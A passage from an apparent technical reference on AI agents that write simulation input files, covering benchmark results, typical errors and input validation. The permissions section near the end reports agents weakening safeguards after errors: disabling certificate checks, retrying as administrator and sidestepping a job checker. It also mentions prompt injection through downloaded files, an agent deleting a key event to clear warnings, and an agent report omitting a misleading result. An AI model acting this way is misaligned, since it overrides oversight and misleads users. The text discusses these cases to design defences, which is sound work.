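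The agent with the detailed instructions came closest. It used the same random seed as the original script but drew the random rock properties cell by cell instead of layer by layer, so the same random numbers ended up in different cells. This mattered little here, because each cell's properties were independent of its neighbours' and the differences averaged out. In rock with connected channels, the differences could have changed where the water went.

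The model from the technical report behaved very differently. The first agent's original script used JutulDarcy's default, which makes the fluids compressible. The agent never considered this a choice, so it did not list it among its assumptions or mention it in the report. The new agent noticed the gap and chose incompressible fluids. In its model, the water quickly sank below the lighter oil and ran along the bottom layer. In the original, compression brought the two densities closer together, and the water spread in a patchy pattern.

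The journal-style paragraph led to the largest differences. The new agent put the production wells in different places and gave the dome a different shape, which changed the pore volume and therefore the amount of water to inject. The paragraph also wrongly stated that the fluids in the original model had constant densities. An agent that overlooks a default can therefore write a methods section that is wrong as well as incomplete.

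This example covers one reservoir, with one reconstruction per text, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Human teams have the same difficulty. Lie and colleagues cite a community comparison on underground carbon dioxide storage whose organisers wrote an unusually detailed description. The 18 teams' results still differed, and unreported setup choices mattered at least as much as the documented ones.

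Lie and colleagues suggest that an agent keep a checklist of every setting a simulator fills in by default, and either record each default or ask the user to confirm it. JutulGPT does not do this yet. A simpler measure is to tell the agent to write every setting into the input file, including those that equal the default. A reviewer can then check those settings in the file, although the agent can only write out the defaults it can identify.

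### What a request should fix

For an MD run, the user and the agent should settle at least the following before the agent writes the file:

- the material, its crystal structure and lattice constant, the dimensions of the system and the number of atoms it should contain
- the unit of every length, speed, time and pressure
- the interatomic potential, by exact file name, version and format
- the boundary in each direction, and what happens to atoms that reach an open one
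- for each phase of the run, the temperature, the pressure or volume, the damping times, the time step and the duration
- the starting velocities and random seeds, or a file with the finished structure if its random details matter
- the quantity to calculate, the formula for it and the part of the run to average over
- the version of the simulation program

An agent can help the user write the specification. *ChatAtom* (Mohanty, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an MD agent that drafts a plan and writes no script until the user approves it. When a user asked it to simulate crack propagation in copper at 300 kelvin, its plan covered the potential, system size, boundaries, crack shape, stretching rate and length of each phase.

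A user can see the choices in a plan but still has to understand what they imply. In this case the plan called for creating the crack by deleting a band of 200 atoms, two atomic layers thick, and the user approved it. Mohanty and colleagues explain that such a defect is a blunt notch rather than a sharp crack, that it might collapse if the crystal had longer to relax, and that the periodic boundaries repeat it every 18 nanometres. The simulated copper withstood a stress of 8.7 gigapascals, more than ten times the strength of ordinary copper. The agent did not mention this difference in its report, so an inexperienced user could have mistaken the number for a property of the metal.

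### Testing 240 LAMMPS scripts

Even a complete request must be turned into an input file that the program accepts. In 2025, Pieter Floris Jacobs and Robert Pollice published a test of how well language models write input files for ORCA, a quantum-chemistry program. According to a summary by Holbrook and colleagues, the models wrote plausible files that often broke ORCA's conventions and syntax, especially without extra training on such files.

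Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, at Purdue University in the United States, carried out a more detailed test with LAMMPS. They gave eight models three tasks and had each model write ten scripts per task, 240 in all. The models had no tools and wrote each script in one go. The requests read like the methods section of a paper:

- Aluminium: equilibrate a crystal at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere, the task that the opening section of this reference goes through line by line.
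- Nickel: melt a crystal by heating it from 300 to 2,500 kelvin at 10 kelvin per picosecond.
- Niobium: fire a block of niobium at a longer one at 2 kilometres per second, in order to study spall, the way a material tears apart inside after a violent impact.

Each script went through four stages of testing:

1. Normalization. A program removes comments, joins commands that run over several lines, writes out loops and replaces variables with their values, so that equivalent scripts look the same.
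2. Parsing. Another program compares each command and its arguments with the grammar of LAMMPS. This is a static check, a test of an input file's text that does not run the simulation.
3. A ten-step run. The researchers shorten every `run` command to ten steps and start LAMMPS. Such a dry run, a very short execution before anyone pays for the full calculation, catches commands in the wrong order, which the parser does not look for. If the script fails, they replace its potential with a dummy that exerts no forces and try again. A script that now runs had its fatal mistake in the lines for the potential.
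4. An accuracy checklist. It covers the lattice constant, the boundaries and size of the system, the temperature and pressure, the time step and damping times, the duration, any heating rate and the starting velocities. Each item has a target value and a tolerance.

| Task (80 scripts each) | Passed the parser | Ran as written | Ran only with the dummy potential | Fully correct as written | Correct except for the potential |
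|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 61 | 6 | 58 | 6 |
| Nickel | 69 | 26 | 31 | 23 | 17 |
| Niobium | 48 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the nickel task, a user who could correct the lines for the potential would have had 40 correct scripts instead of 23. The niobium scripts had no such simple fix. Only 13 of them ran, and 12 of those simulated something other than the requested impact.

### Models from before and during 2026

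Five of the eight models came out in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) and three in 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7).

| Models | Passed the parser | Ran as written | Fully correct | Correct on aluminium | Correct on nickel | Correct on niobium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from 2024 and 2025 | 111 of 150 (74%) | 48 of 150 (32%) | 41 of 150 (27%) | 33 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
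| Three from 2026 | 82 of 90 (91%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 41 of 90 (46%) | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The accuracy figures in the two rows are not quite comparable. Experts checked the older models' scripts by hand, because a program cannot reliably recognise all the ways a LAMMPS script can be right or wrong. Holbrook and colleagues still used a program to check the newer models' scripts, and no expert has yet confirmed its scores. The rise from 27 to 46% is therefore provisional. The zero for niobium is also provisional, since the program may have rejected an unusual but correct script. The first two columns are safer to compare, because the same software tested both groups of models.

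On aluminium and nickel, the newer models wrote 41 scripts that ran as written, and all of them passed the automatic checklist. On niobium, nine scripts ran and none passed. The main difficulty in the simple tasks was therefore getting a script to run, but a script for a complicated task may run and still be wrong.

The newer models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 20 correct scripts out of 30, for $0.45 in total. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, wrote seven for $5.64. It kept placing the `run_style` command before the commands that create the simulation box, which LAMMPS does not allow. GPT-5, one of the older models, wrote the only correct niobium script.

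Mohanty and colleagues tested more recent models, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on eight LAMMPS tasks. When they prompted the six models directly, 92 of 144 scripts ran to completion, including between 9 and 19 of the 24 scripts from each model. These were full runs on different tasks, so the results cannot be compared with the Purdue test to measure progress. Given only one attempt, models from 2026 still often write a LAMMPS file that fails. The agents in CompMat-Bench also did worst at preparing inputs.

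### The wrong format for a potential

The most frequent mistake in the Purdue test was specifying the potential incorrectly, which happened in nearly a third of the older models' scripts. Agents that can run LAMMPS also often make this mistake. In MDGYM, Kumar and colleagues attributed 17.6% of the errors in failed LAMMPS runs to the potential.

According to the LAMMPS manual, `eam` reads a file for a single element, with the atomic number and mass on the second line. `eam/alloy` reads a file that can hold several elements. Its first three lines are comments, and the fourth lists the elements. The command in the script must also name the element for each type of atom. `eam/fs` reads a similar file, but the electron density an atom supplies can also depend on the element of the atom that receives it. For a pure metal, `eam/alloy` and `eam/fs` files have the same layout, so confusing those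 two does no harm, unlike confusing either with `eam`.

File names normally end in `.eam`, `.eam.alloy` or `.eam.fs`, which shows the format. In the Purdue test, the instructions called the file `prompt1.potential`, so the models had to infer the format from the request. The aluminium request specified an "EAM alloy potential", but the nickel request specified only an "EAM potential". All ten of Claude Opus 4's aluminium scripts ran as written, but none of its ten nickel scripts did, although all ten ran with the dummy potential and eight had no other mistake. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between the two tasks. A user can prevent the format error by giving the agent the real file name.

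### Generic values and wrong units

Models also filled gaps with generic numbers. The Purdue requests do not state the lattice constant or the time step, and the nickel request also omits the damping times. A specialist would supply these routinely. Besides using the placeholder lattice constant of 1 ångström, the models sometimes wrote time steps and damping times that were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models not to assume any value missing from the description.

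The model must calculate some input values from the request. Heating nickel by 2,200 kelvin at 10 kelvin per picosecond takes 220 picoseconds, or 220,000 steps of one femtosecond. If the model chooses a step of two femtoseconds, it must halve the number of steps, or the metal will heat at half the requested rate. Wrong heating rates were a frequent error on this task.

The speed of the niobium projectile is the clearest example of a unit error. The request gives 2 kilometres per second. In the `metal` units of LAMMPS, speeds are in ångströms per picosecond, and

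2 km/s = 2,000 m/s = 2 × 10¹³ Å/s = 20 Å/ps.

Models frequently wrote 2000, apparently because they used metres per second. This makes the projectile travel at 200 kilometres per second, which is 100 times too fast and gives it 10,000 times too much kinetic energy. The motion towards the target should give each niobium atom about 1.9 electronvolts of energy. Instead it gives each atom about 19,000, over two thousand times the energy needed to remove an atom from the crystal. Under `real` units, speeds are in ångströms per femtosecond, so the correct number would be 0.02.

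The parser cannot catch this, since 2000 is a valid number. The ten-step dry run does not test the collision properly either. The blocks start 15 ångströms apart, and with a time step of one femtosecond, a projectile at the correct speed moves 0.2 ångströms in ten steps and needs 750 steps to cross the gap. A mistake that only matters once the blocks meet can therefore pass the dry run.

### Invented and misplaced commands

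The niobium request requires adding the impact speed to the atoms' thermal motion. Some models wrote `velocity projectile add` followed by the speed, but LAMMPS has no such option. Holbrook and colleagues found it elsewhere only once, in a user forum post, and suspect that models extrapolate from how people would naturally phrase the operation. The parser easily detects invented options like this, but a person reading the script may miss them because they look sensible.

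The correct form is `velocity projectile set`, followed by the three velocity components and `sum yes`. Without `sum yes`, the new velocity replaces the thermal motion, and the projectile flies at absolute zero. LAMMPS's *velocity command* also lists a `units` keyword, with the values `box` and `lattice`. The default, `lattice`, measures speed in lattice spacings per picosecond. Niobium's lattice spacing is 3.3 ångströms, so a model that converts the speed correctly to 20 ångströms per picosecond but leaves out `units box` sets the projectile's speed to 66 ångströms per picosecond, or 6.6 kilometres per second.

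Models can also put real commands in the wrong place. Mohanty and colleagues had their models take potentials from OpenKIM, an online library. A script that uses OpenKIM needs a `kim init` command before it creates the simulation box and a `kim interactions` command afterward. Reversing the two commands was a common reason for failure. Other scripts referred to a quantity they had never defined or had already deleted, or used a keyword that did not suit the requested crystal.

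One mistake in the same test concerned when LAMMPS evaluates an expression. The task was to calculate the energy needed to create a vacancy, a missing atom, in copper. If E_N is the energy of the perfect crystal of N atoms and E_(N−1) the energy after the removal of one atom, the vacancy energy is

E_v = E_(N−1) − ((N − 1)/N) E_N.

Seven of the 15 directly prompted scripts that ran gave a wrong value. They used `variable e0 equal pe` to save the energy of the perfect crystal, but this stores the expression `pe` rather than its current value. Writing `$(pe)` instead of `pe` stores the value. When the scripts used `e0` later, LAMMPS recalculated the energy for the crystal that already had the vacancy. The formula then reduces to E_(N−1)/N, which is about −3.5 electronvolts for copper, while the correct value for this potential is 1.27. A specialist would know that a negative vacancy energy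 is impossible, because vacancies would then form on their own throughout the crystal, but LAMMPS gives no warning.

### Faulty geometry

The niobium request gives the blocks in unit cells, 20 × 20 × 20 for the projectile and 20 × 20 × 40 for the target, but the gap in nanometres. LAMMPS normally reads the dimensions of a region in lattice spacings. The gap of 1.5 nanometres, or 15 ångströms, is about 4.5 lattice spacings. Writing 15 in the script creates a gap of 5 nanometres, and writing 1.5 creates a gap of half a nanometre. The models' scripts contained wrong gaps, reversed blocks and regions of the wrong size, and in some the target was missing from the box.

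The request also specifies free boundaries along the direction of impact, and LAMMPS offers two kinds. A shrink-wrapped boundary moves with the outermost atoms. A fixed boundary stays in place, so the box needs empty space for the atoms that fly off after the collision. Both are valid, and a model has to predict what will happen during the run to choose between them.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that the models could often handle each part of this task separately but could not keep the parts consistent. Checking the number of atoms is a simple way to catch some of these mistakes. Niobium has two atoms per unit cell, so the two blocks together should contain 48,000 atoms, and LAMMPS prints the number it creates.

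GROMACS users face a similar problem because a simulation needs several files that have to agree: the coordinates, the topology (which describes the molecules and their bonds), and the settings. In MDGYM, 29% of the GROMACS errors were mismatches between coordinates and topology, 22% were other topology problems, and 23% were wrong settings.

### Giving the checker to the agent

Holbrook and colleagues also packaged normalization, the parser and the ten-step run as a skill for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent submits a script and gets back each faulty line, the word that caused the problem and the error message. The skill also contains a guide to fixing the most common mistakes from the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did the three tasks once with this tool, and an expert examined all six scripts.

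Five were fully correct, including Opus 4.7's script for niobium. Sonnet 4.6's niobium script multiplied the box dimensions by the lattice constant, although LAMMPS was already measuring them in lattice spacings. This made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. The script passed every automatic stage because a box of the wrong size doesn't cause a syntax error or a crash. Only a person who looked at the simulated system or its thermodynamic output would have found the error.

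Five out of six is far better than the results without the tool, but the checker may not account for most of the improvement. Both models' first drafts passed nearly all the automatic stages, so there was little to repair. The agents also had the repair guide and access to the folder with the potential files, where they could have looked up the format. They did much more work on each script, too. Opus 4.7 produced about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per script as an agent, compared with about 280 when it wrote a script in one go. Holbrook and colleagues did not run the same agents without the skill, which would have separated these effects, and six scripts are too few for a reliable success rate.

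*ChatAtom* provides a larger comparison. Its critic, a separate model call that reviews a script and can send it back, checks each draft against a list of written rules. With the same models and requests, the number of scripts that ran rose from 92 to 123 of 144. After Mohanty and colleagues turned the remaining errors into more rules, 132 ran. On the three tasks with a published reference value, correct results rose from 25 to 50 of 54. But the added rules came from mistakes on the same eight tasks, so they may help less with new tasks.

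Feedback from real runs also helps weaker models, though not always enough. *MDAgent2* (Shi, A and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write LAMMPS scripts and gave it three attempts at each task. At least one attempt ran on 14% of the tasks without this feedback, and on 38% when a system executed the scripts and returned the errors for correction. Experts rated the code about 9.3 out of 10 for readability, robustness and physical correctness in both conditions, so a script can look excellent to a specialist and still fail to run.

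Another approach is to have ordinary software write the syntax, so that the model supplies only the content. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test with particle-physics programs, this raised the number of passed tasks from 21 to 159 out of 210.

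## Restricting and testing inputs before they run

Ordinary software can write the syntax of an input file and decide whether the file may run, so anyone who sets up a simulation agent has to choose how much freedom to give the model. At one extreme, the model can write any file, and nothing tests it until the simulation runs. At the other, the model only fills in values in a structure that people designed, and software rejects whatever does not fit.

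### Why a 90% success rate is not enough

Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatticeMind* that an agent with a 90% success rate is much less than 90% as useful as a perfect one, because in large studies its failures keep causing silent errors and wasting computing time. Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *LARA-HPC*, consider even a 95% success rate too low for a supercomputer.

Suppose an agent sets up 5,000 calculations for a study and gets 90% of them right, leaving 500 faulty. If 450 of those crash, the user can find and repeat them, but the other 50 finish and are mixed in with 4,500 correct runs, and nothing marks them as wrong. More calculations are faulty when each has several stages. With three stages, each set up correctly 90% of the time, only 73% (0.9³) of the calculations are right throughout, and about 1,350 of the 5,000 are faulty. Real campaigns can be much larger.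 The Open Quantum Materials Database held about 300,000 DFT calculations in 2015, so an error rate of 10% would have meant 30,000 faulty runs, and even 1% would have meant 3,000.

Silent errors are a much stronger reason than crashes to consider 90% unacceptable, because a user who wants to find those 50 wrong results has to examine all 4,550 finished runs. Crashes alone would not be enough, since researchers already accept high failure rates. Vegh and colleagues cite a study of molecular fragments in which 25.1% of more than 12,000 calculations failed, until automatic error correction reduced the rate to 1.2%. In a campaign on inorganic crystals, 14.5% of the workflows failed despite such correction.

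### A dry run by the simulation program

LARA-HPC writes Python scripts for BigDFT, a DFT program designed for very large systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 infers the physical settings from the request, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handles narrower steps using retrieved tutorials. Software then parses the script, checks that its commands exist in BigDFT, and starts a dry run, in which BigDFT reads the input, sets up the grid and other data it needs, and estimates the memory required, but does not begin the computationally demanding step of solving for the electrons. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

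Such a dry run can catch physical mistakes that a static check would miss. In one example, a script gave a single hydrogen atom a spin polarization of two, which is impossible with one electron. The Python was valid and the command existed, but BigDFT stopped with a message that described the conflict. It caught the mistake only because its developers had written a test for this case. For a program without a dry-run mode, a very short run, like the ten steps in the Purdue test, is a partial substitute.

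The dry run also estimates how much memory a job needs. Dawson and colleagues asked the agent to calculate the binding energy of a water molecule on a titanium dioxide surface, a 291-atom system, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. With eight nodes, each process would have needed an estimated 6,935 megabytes, more than the 6,656 available. With ten nodes, the estimate fell to 5,473, so the agent recommended ten. Without the dry run, the user might have waited in the queue for a job that then ran out of memory.

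These examples show that the method can work, but not how often. Dawson and colleagues write that validation makes the workflows significantly more robust, but they report no success rate or comparison with the same agent without the dry run. They also planned a final review to check whether the script suits the user's question, but the tested version does not include it.

### A contract for chained calculations

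Many DFT studies chain calculations. To find a material's density of states, which is the number of electron states at each energy, a user normally runs one calculation to find the electron density and then a second that reuses it. An agent can write two valid input files but leave out the link between them, or point the second file to the density of a different structure.

LatticeMind first has a model write a contract, which lists the stages, the files each stage needs and produces, and the checks each stage must pass before it runs. Further model calls choose the settings, build the atomic structure and write the input files. Fixed software then tests the whole project without using a language model. It compares the fields and value types with the rules of the DFT program, looks for missing files, confirms that each stage reuses the density named in the contract, and applies simple tests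 to the geometry. If something is wrong, the step that wrote the faulty file gets the specific error. After three failed rounds of repair, the workflow stops.

Vegh and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 44 tasks with RESCU, a DFT program that is probably much rarer than VASP in language models' training data. With each of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), the system matched every reference result within tolerance. Of the 132 runs, 119 passed with the first validated plan and 13 needed one round of repair.

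To find out which parts mattered, they ran 23 of the tasks, mostly harder ones, three times each with GPT-5.4-mini in several versions of the system.

| Version of the system | Runs passed, of 69 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 |
| Model with documentation | 1 |
| Documentation and contract | 40 |
| Documentation, contract and checks that can only reject | 55 |
| Complete system, with repair before the run | 69 |
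| Complete system without the contract | 60 |
| Repair only after a failed run | 49 |

The last row is the most relevant baseline because many existing agents work this way. It passed 71% of the runs, compared with 100% for the complete system, and used about twice as many tokens per success. It attempted 14 repairs after failed runs, and only five worked. This baseline had neither the contract nor the checks, so the gain of 29 percentage points is their combined effect.

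A stronger model would probably gain less than GPT-5.4-mini, which is small. In CompMat-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon completed every fully guided workflow without a contract. The model's familiarity with the program also matters. With VASP, GPT-5.4-mini on its own wrote inputs that ran in 7 of 19 tasks, but it never carried the density from one stage to the next in any of the 13 chains. LatticeMind passed all 19 tasks.

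A perfect score on 44 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 92%, which would mean 400 faulty runs in 5,000. The tests therefore can't show that LatticeMind meets the standard its developers set.

### Calculating the physical setup with fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that leaves even more of the work to ordinary software. The agent prepares simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage for GEOS, a program that can compute fluid flow through rock together with the rock's deformation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the request, extracts the numbers and writes the parts of the input that no rule covers. Fixed code converts units, repairs links between parts of the file, and calculates the starting state and the well controls.

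The starting pressure shows why this helps. Brine at rest carries the weight of the brine above it, so the pressure at depth d is about p₀ + ρgd, where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure rises by 49 megapascals over the five kilometres of depth in the test problems. A 2% error in the density would shift the pressure at the bottom by about one megapascal, and the brine would start to flow before anything was injected. Fixed code avoids this by taking the density from the same fluid model that GEOS will use.

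Before the run, software checks whether the file has a structure that GEOS accepts, whether its values are physically possible together, and whether they match the request. A dry run cannot do the last check. In one problem, the user asked for 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The model's files injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop on time. At 10 kilograms per second for the whole period, the rock would have received 12.5 times the requested mass. Comparing the file with the request exposes this error, but the simulations still passed a mass-balance test because the rock contained exactly what the wells had injected.

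Taverniers and colleagues measured the effect in 80 attempts at two flow problems, 20 for each of four versions of the system. They accepted an attempt only if the run finished and both the input and the results passed all the checks. The model alone wrote 5 structurally valid files out of 20, and none led to an accepted run. With documentation, examples and instructions, all 20 files were structurally valid, but still none led to an accepted run. Adding automatic correction of the structure also produced no accepted runs. When fixed code also calculated the physical setup, all 20 attempts were accepted.

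The increase from 0 to 20 is large, but Taverniers and colleagues tested the rules on the same two problems they had used to develop them. On a new problem, the rules might be missing or wrong. In a smaller test with OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluid flow, similar rules raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% on one version of a dam-break problem and from 10% to 60% on another.

A check can also be weaker than its name suggests. The system's permeability check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of a requested value. It catches a large unit error, but not a sealing layer assigned the storage rock's permeability. Users who rely on automatic checks should therefore read the rule behind each one. In a separate test, a language model used as a critic found all 12 planted contradictions but approved only one of 12 valid inputs, so it could not easily replace such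 checks.

Repairs need limits as well. During development, the agent rewrote a whole file to remove warnings and deleted the event that drove the simulation. GEOS then exited without calculating any time steps. For files supplied by a user, the system now allows changes to only one named part and checks that the rest still works. It corrected three planted defects this way, each with a single edit.

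### Calculations that no template covers

The main objection to fixed structures is that they exclude calculations their designers did not foresee. Dawson and colleagues use atomization energy as an example, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms:

E_atomization = Σ E_atom − E_molecule.

A programmer can write a tool for this, but the user may then want to treat the inner electrons differently, change the spin of the isolated atoms, or test whether a finer grid changes the answer. Each variation needs another tool or a more complicated one, and an agent restricted to the existing tools cannot add a step that turns out to be necessary. LARA-HPC instead lets the model write new code and relies on the dry run to test it. In one case, the model extended a script so that it could vary the size of the low-resolution region around each atom.

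The stricter approach takes extra work to extend. To include faults that can slip in the storage simulations, Taverniers and colleagues had to add rules for friction, fault permeability and the initial stress in the rock. They say any new physics will need the same kind of work.

LatticeMind's contract is a compromise that lets the system combine familiar stages in a new order. Vegh and colleagues used it to study rhodium clusters on a semiconductor, following a procedure that experts had designed for this purpose. The system regenerated all 23 input files and passed the checks on their structure and links. But each stage was a standard type of calculation, so this doesn't show that the system could handle a new type.

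For a new kind of calculation, it makes sense to let the model write the input file freely, test the file with a dry run, and have a person examine the first few results. Once the method is settled, the user can turn it into a fixed template for the thousands of runs that follow. No one has tested this sequence as a whole, but it applies the strictest checks where one mistake would be repeated most often.

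### The wrong physical question

No check before a run can establish that the user asked the right physical question. In the Purdue test, for example, the request was to heat a nickel crystal at 10 kelvin per picosecond. Software can confirm every number in that request, but this is the wrong simulation if the user wants to know nickel's melting point. A perfect crystal without surfaces, heated that fast, stays solid well above the temperature at which real nickel melts, so even a correct input file would give an answer that is too high.

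Checks that compare a file with the request cannot catch a mistake in the request itself. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow can pass their dry run and still be poorly suited to the question. Vegh and colleagues likewise leave experts to judge whether the chosen physical model is adequate.

### Calling the model only when the rules run out

Once a person has approved a method, the model may have little left to do. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-MD*, used a language model to help plan a study of how clay loses water as the air dries, then used fixed rules to run it. The study covered five clays at three humidities. After each segment of simulation, software checked whether the amount of water and the spacing of the clay layers had settled. If both had, it saved the state and moved to the next humidity; otherwise, it continued the run. If the rules gave no clear result,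 it stopped and requested a review.

The campaign took 120 segments and needed no model calls during production. The rules still adapted to each case, as some states settled after 2 million steps while one needed 42 million. Only one state stopped for review, because of a faulty rule. The software had counted steps inherited from the previous humidity towards the limit for the current one, so it stopped the run at step 60.1 million, although only 18 million steps belonged to that state. Fixed rules repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs, so they need testing too.

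After the campaign, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the evidence from this case and from an earlier one involving an outdated restart file, and it identified the cause of both. Two cases are too few to tell how reliable it would be. Wang and colleagues also did not compare costs or errors with those of an agent that calls a model at every step.

During a review, the model can recommend an action, but the system does not let it start jobs or edit files. The only setting the model may change is the length of the next segment. Riskier decisions go to a person, as do cases where the model is unavailable or gives an invalid answer. The software also limits the number of calls.

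### Permissions on shared computers

An agent can write a valid input file and still be unsafe to leave alone on a supercomputer. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity on a Harvard University cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who used coding agents made up 19.5% of users but 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU time.

Some agents responded to an error by weakening a safeguard. They opened files to every user, turned off the checks that confirm a website's identity, or retried a command with administrator rights. Others ran calculations on the login nodes, which all users share for light work such as editing files, and one server was open to the internet without a password. Agents also used a forced-delete command 5.6 times as often per user as people did. People who use agents may do different work from those who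 don't, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent. In 3.5% of commands of the form `rm -rf $VAR/`, the variable was empty, which makes the target the root of the whole file system. These dangerous commands are a reason for limits whether or not agents caused the difference in use.

**Shell access.** An agent with a shell can run any command that the user's account allows, including commands that bypass the checks. It may not follow a rule in its instructions unless software enforces that rule. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) presents a checker for job requests. In a test on 30 requests that broke the rules, the checker rejected 29 and held the other for approval. It also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests. But the agent still had a shell, and in all four of the paper's scientific cases, it submitted jobs directly to the scheduler without using the checker.

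LARA-HPC gives the model no shell and no direct access to the scheduler. The model can only choose values, such as the number of nodes, in a job script that a person wrote. The submitted program is also a risk because it normally runs with all the rights of the user's account. A sandbox, an environment that exposes only selected files, network connections and passwords, can limit the damage. LatticeMind runs its generated analysis scripts in a sandbox where they cannot use the network, start other programs or write outside the project folder.

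**Job size and total computing use.** An agent can submit many small jobs, so a limit on each job does not limit total computing use. Liu and colleagues propose a budget for the whole task, for example two retries and eight hours on a graphics processor, but their checker does not yet add up use across requests. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing checks stop once the scheduler accepts a job, so nothing monitors the job as it runs. The scheduler should therefore enforce time and memory limits during the run.

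**Network access.** At Harvard, 77.2% of the agent users had agents that fetched something from outside through the login nodes, mostly code and packages. A downloaded file can contain instructions that the agent then follows as if they came from the user. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, which is another reason to limit access. A simulation agent can often work with only a connection to the model's provider and the software and potentials that a person has downloaded in advance. However, *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) notes that even an approved, encrypted request to a language model can carry protected data out of the facility.

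**Approval.** An agent can reasonably read files in its project folder, write inputs there and start dry runs without asking. A person should approve the first full run of a new method, any use of resources beyond the budget, any deletion outside the project folder and any new network connection. Liu and colleagues also want control to return to the researcher after repeated failures or when the agent proposes to change the scientific aim. An agent must not, for instance, make a failing job succeed by dropping a required calculation or loosening an error tolerance. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the success criteria where the agent cannot edit them.

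## Finding runs that finish but give wrong results

An agent can stay within its permissions, write an input file that passes every check, and still produce a wrong number. Taverniers and colleagues list simulations that complete with an unnoticed setup error among four recurring failures of language models that write simulation inputs. Finding such an error requires testing the result itself.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

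*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's mistakes by the damage they do and by how easily a person can notice them. Besides the loud and silent errors described in the opening section, it includes benign errors, which depart from the instructions but leave the result valid.

The same setting can cause a benign error, a silent error or a crash, depending on its value. Suppose the instructions specify a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent writes 1, the run needs twice as many steps but the physics is sound, so the error is benign. If it writes 3, the run finishes with wrong thermodynamic properties, which is a silent error. If it writes 10, the simulation crashes.

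The boundaries depend on the fastest vibration in the system. With the usual method for advancing the atoms, a vibration of period P becomes unstable once the time step exceeds P/π. A carbon-hydrogen bond vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds, so the limit is about 3.5 femtoseconds. A step of 3 femtoseconds is just below the limit, so the run finishes, but the simulated bond vibrates about 20% too fast. In the aluminium crystal from the opening section, the fastest vibrations take about 100 femtoseconds, so a step of 3 femtoseconds would do no harm.

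### Scripts that measure the wrong thing

Park and colleagues, at Seoul National University, built Paimon, a system in which one language model plans the study and assigns subtasks, and a separate agent handles each program, such as LAMMPS. They tested the LAMMPS agent on three tasks: measuring how far lithium ions move in a battery electrolyte, recording the heat flux needed to calculate a thermal conductivity, and depositing copper atoms on a slab of tantalum nitride.

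In the simplest version, the agent ran on GPT-5-mini and could look things up in the LAMMPS manual. In the second, the larger GPT-5 marked the passages on each manual page that mattered for the task. The third added a critic, made up of two GPT-5 calls that read everything the agent had done and could send the script back before it ran. A fourth version, used only on the hardest task, had the newer GPT-5.4 in every role. The first three versions each wrote 100 scripts per task, and the fourth wrote 50.

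| Task | Manual only | With annotations | With annotations and critic | The same with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium displacement | 1% | 66% | above 66% | not run |
| Heat flux | 42% | 72% | 95% | not run |
| Copper deposition | 0% | 19% | 34% | 64% |

A language model graded the scripts against fixed yes-or-no questions. Three experts also ran and examined 50 of them without seeing the model's grades, and their judgments matched the model's on all 50. Every script would have passed a syntax check.

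The 1% in the first row came from a single option. The diffusion coefficient D follows from the mean squared displacement, the average squared distance that the ions have moved from their starting points after a time t:

D = ⟨|r(t) − r(0)|²⟩ / 6t.

The instructions told the agent to keep the system as a whole from drifting. The agent also switched on the `com` option in the command that measures displacement. This option subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms, here only the lithium ions, and so removes part of their real motion. If N ions move independently, the result is too low by a fraction 1/N, or 10% with ten ions, which does not look odd. All 99 failed scripts contained this mistake. A user who ran the agent five times would have found that the answers agreed closely.

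The heat-flux task uses the Green–Kubo formula, which gives the thermal conductivity κ from the way random fluctuations in the heat flux J die away:

κ = (V / 3k_BT²) ∫ ⟨J(0)·J(t)⟩ dt,

where V is the volume, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. To calculate J, LAMMPS needs the stress on each atom that comes from forces alone, which requires the option `virial`. Without it, LAMMPS adds a term for the atoms' motion that does not belong there, and the run still delivers a conductivity. This omission was the most frequent failure. The critic caught it by comparing the script with the manual page on heat flux, and the agent then added the option.

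In the copper task, the agent's mistakes were usually in how it defined the region where new atoms enter the box. A restriction on this region appears on the manual's page for the `deposit` command, not the page for `region`, and the annotating model was given only one page at a time. This mistake causes a loud error, one that makes the run visibly fail. Of the five GPT-5.4 scripts that the experts graded, two had loud errors and none had silent ones, while all five lithium scripts from the simplest version had silent errors. The sample is small, but it shows why a pass rate alone is not enough to judge risk, because an agent can retry after a crash, but a silent error might lead a user to publish the wrong diffusion coefficient.

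### From one script to a five-stage study

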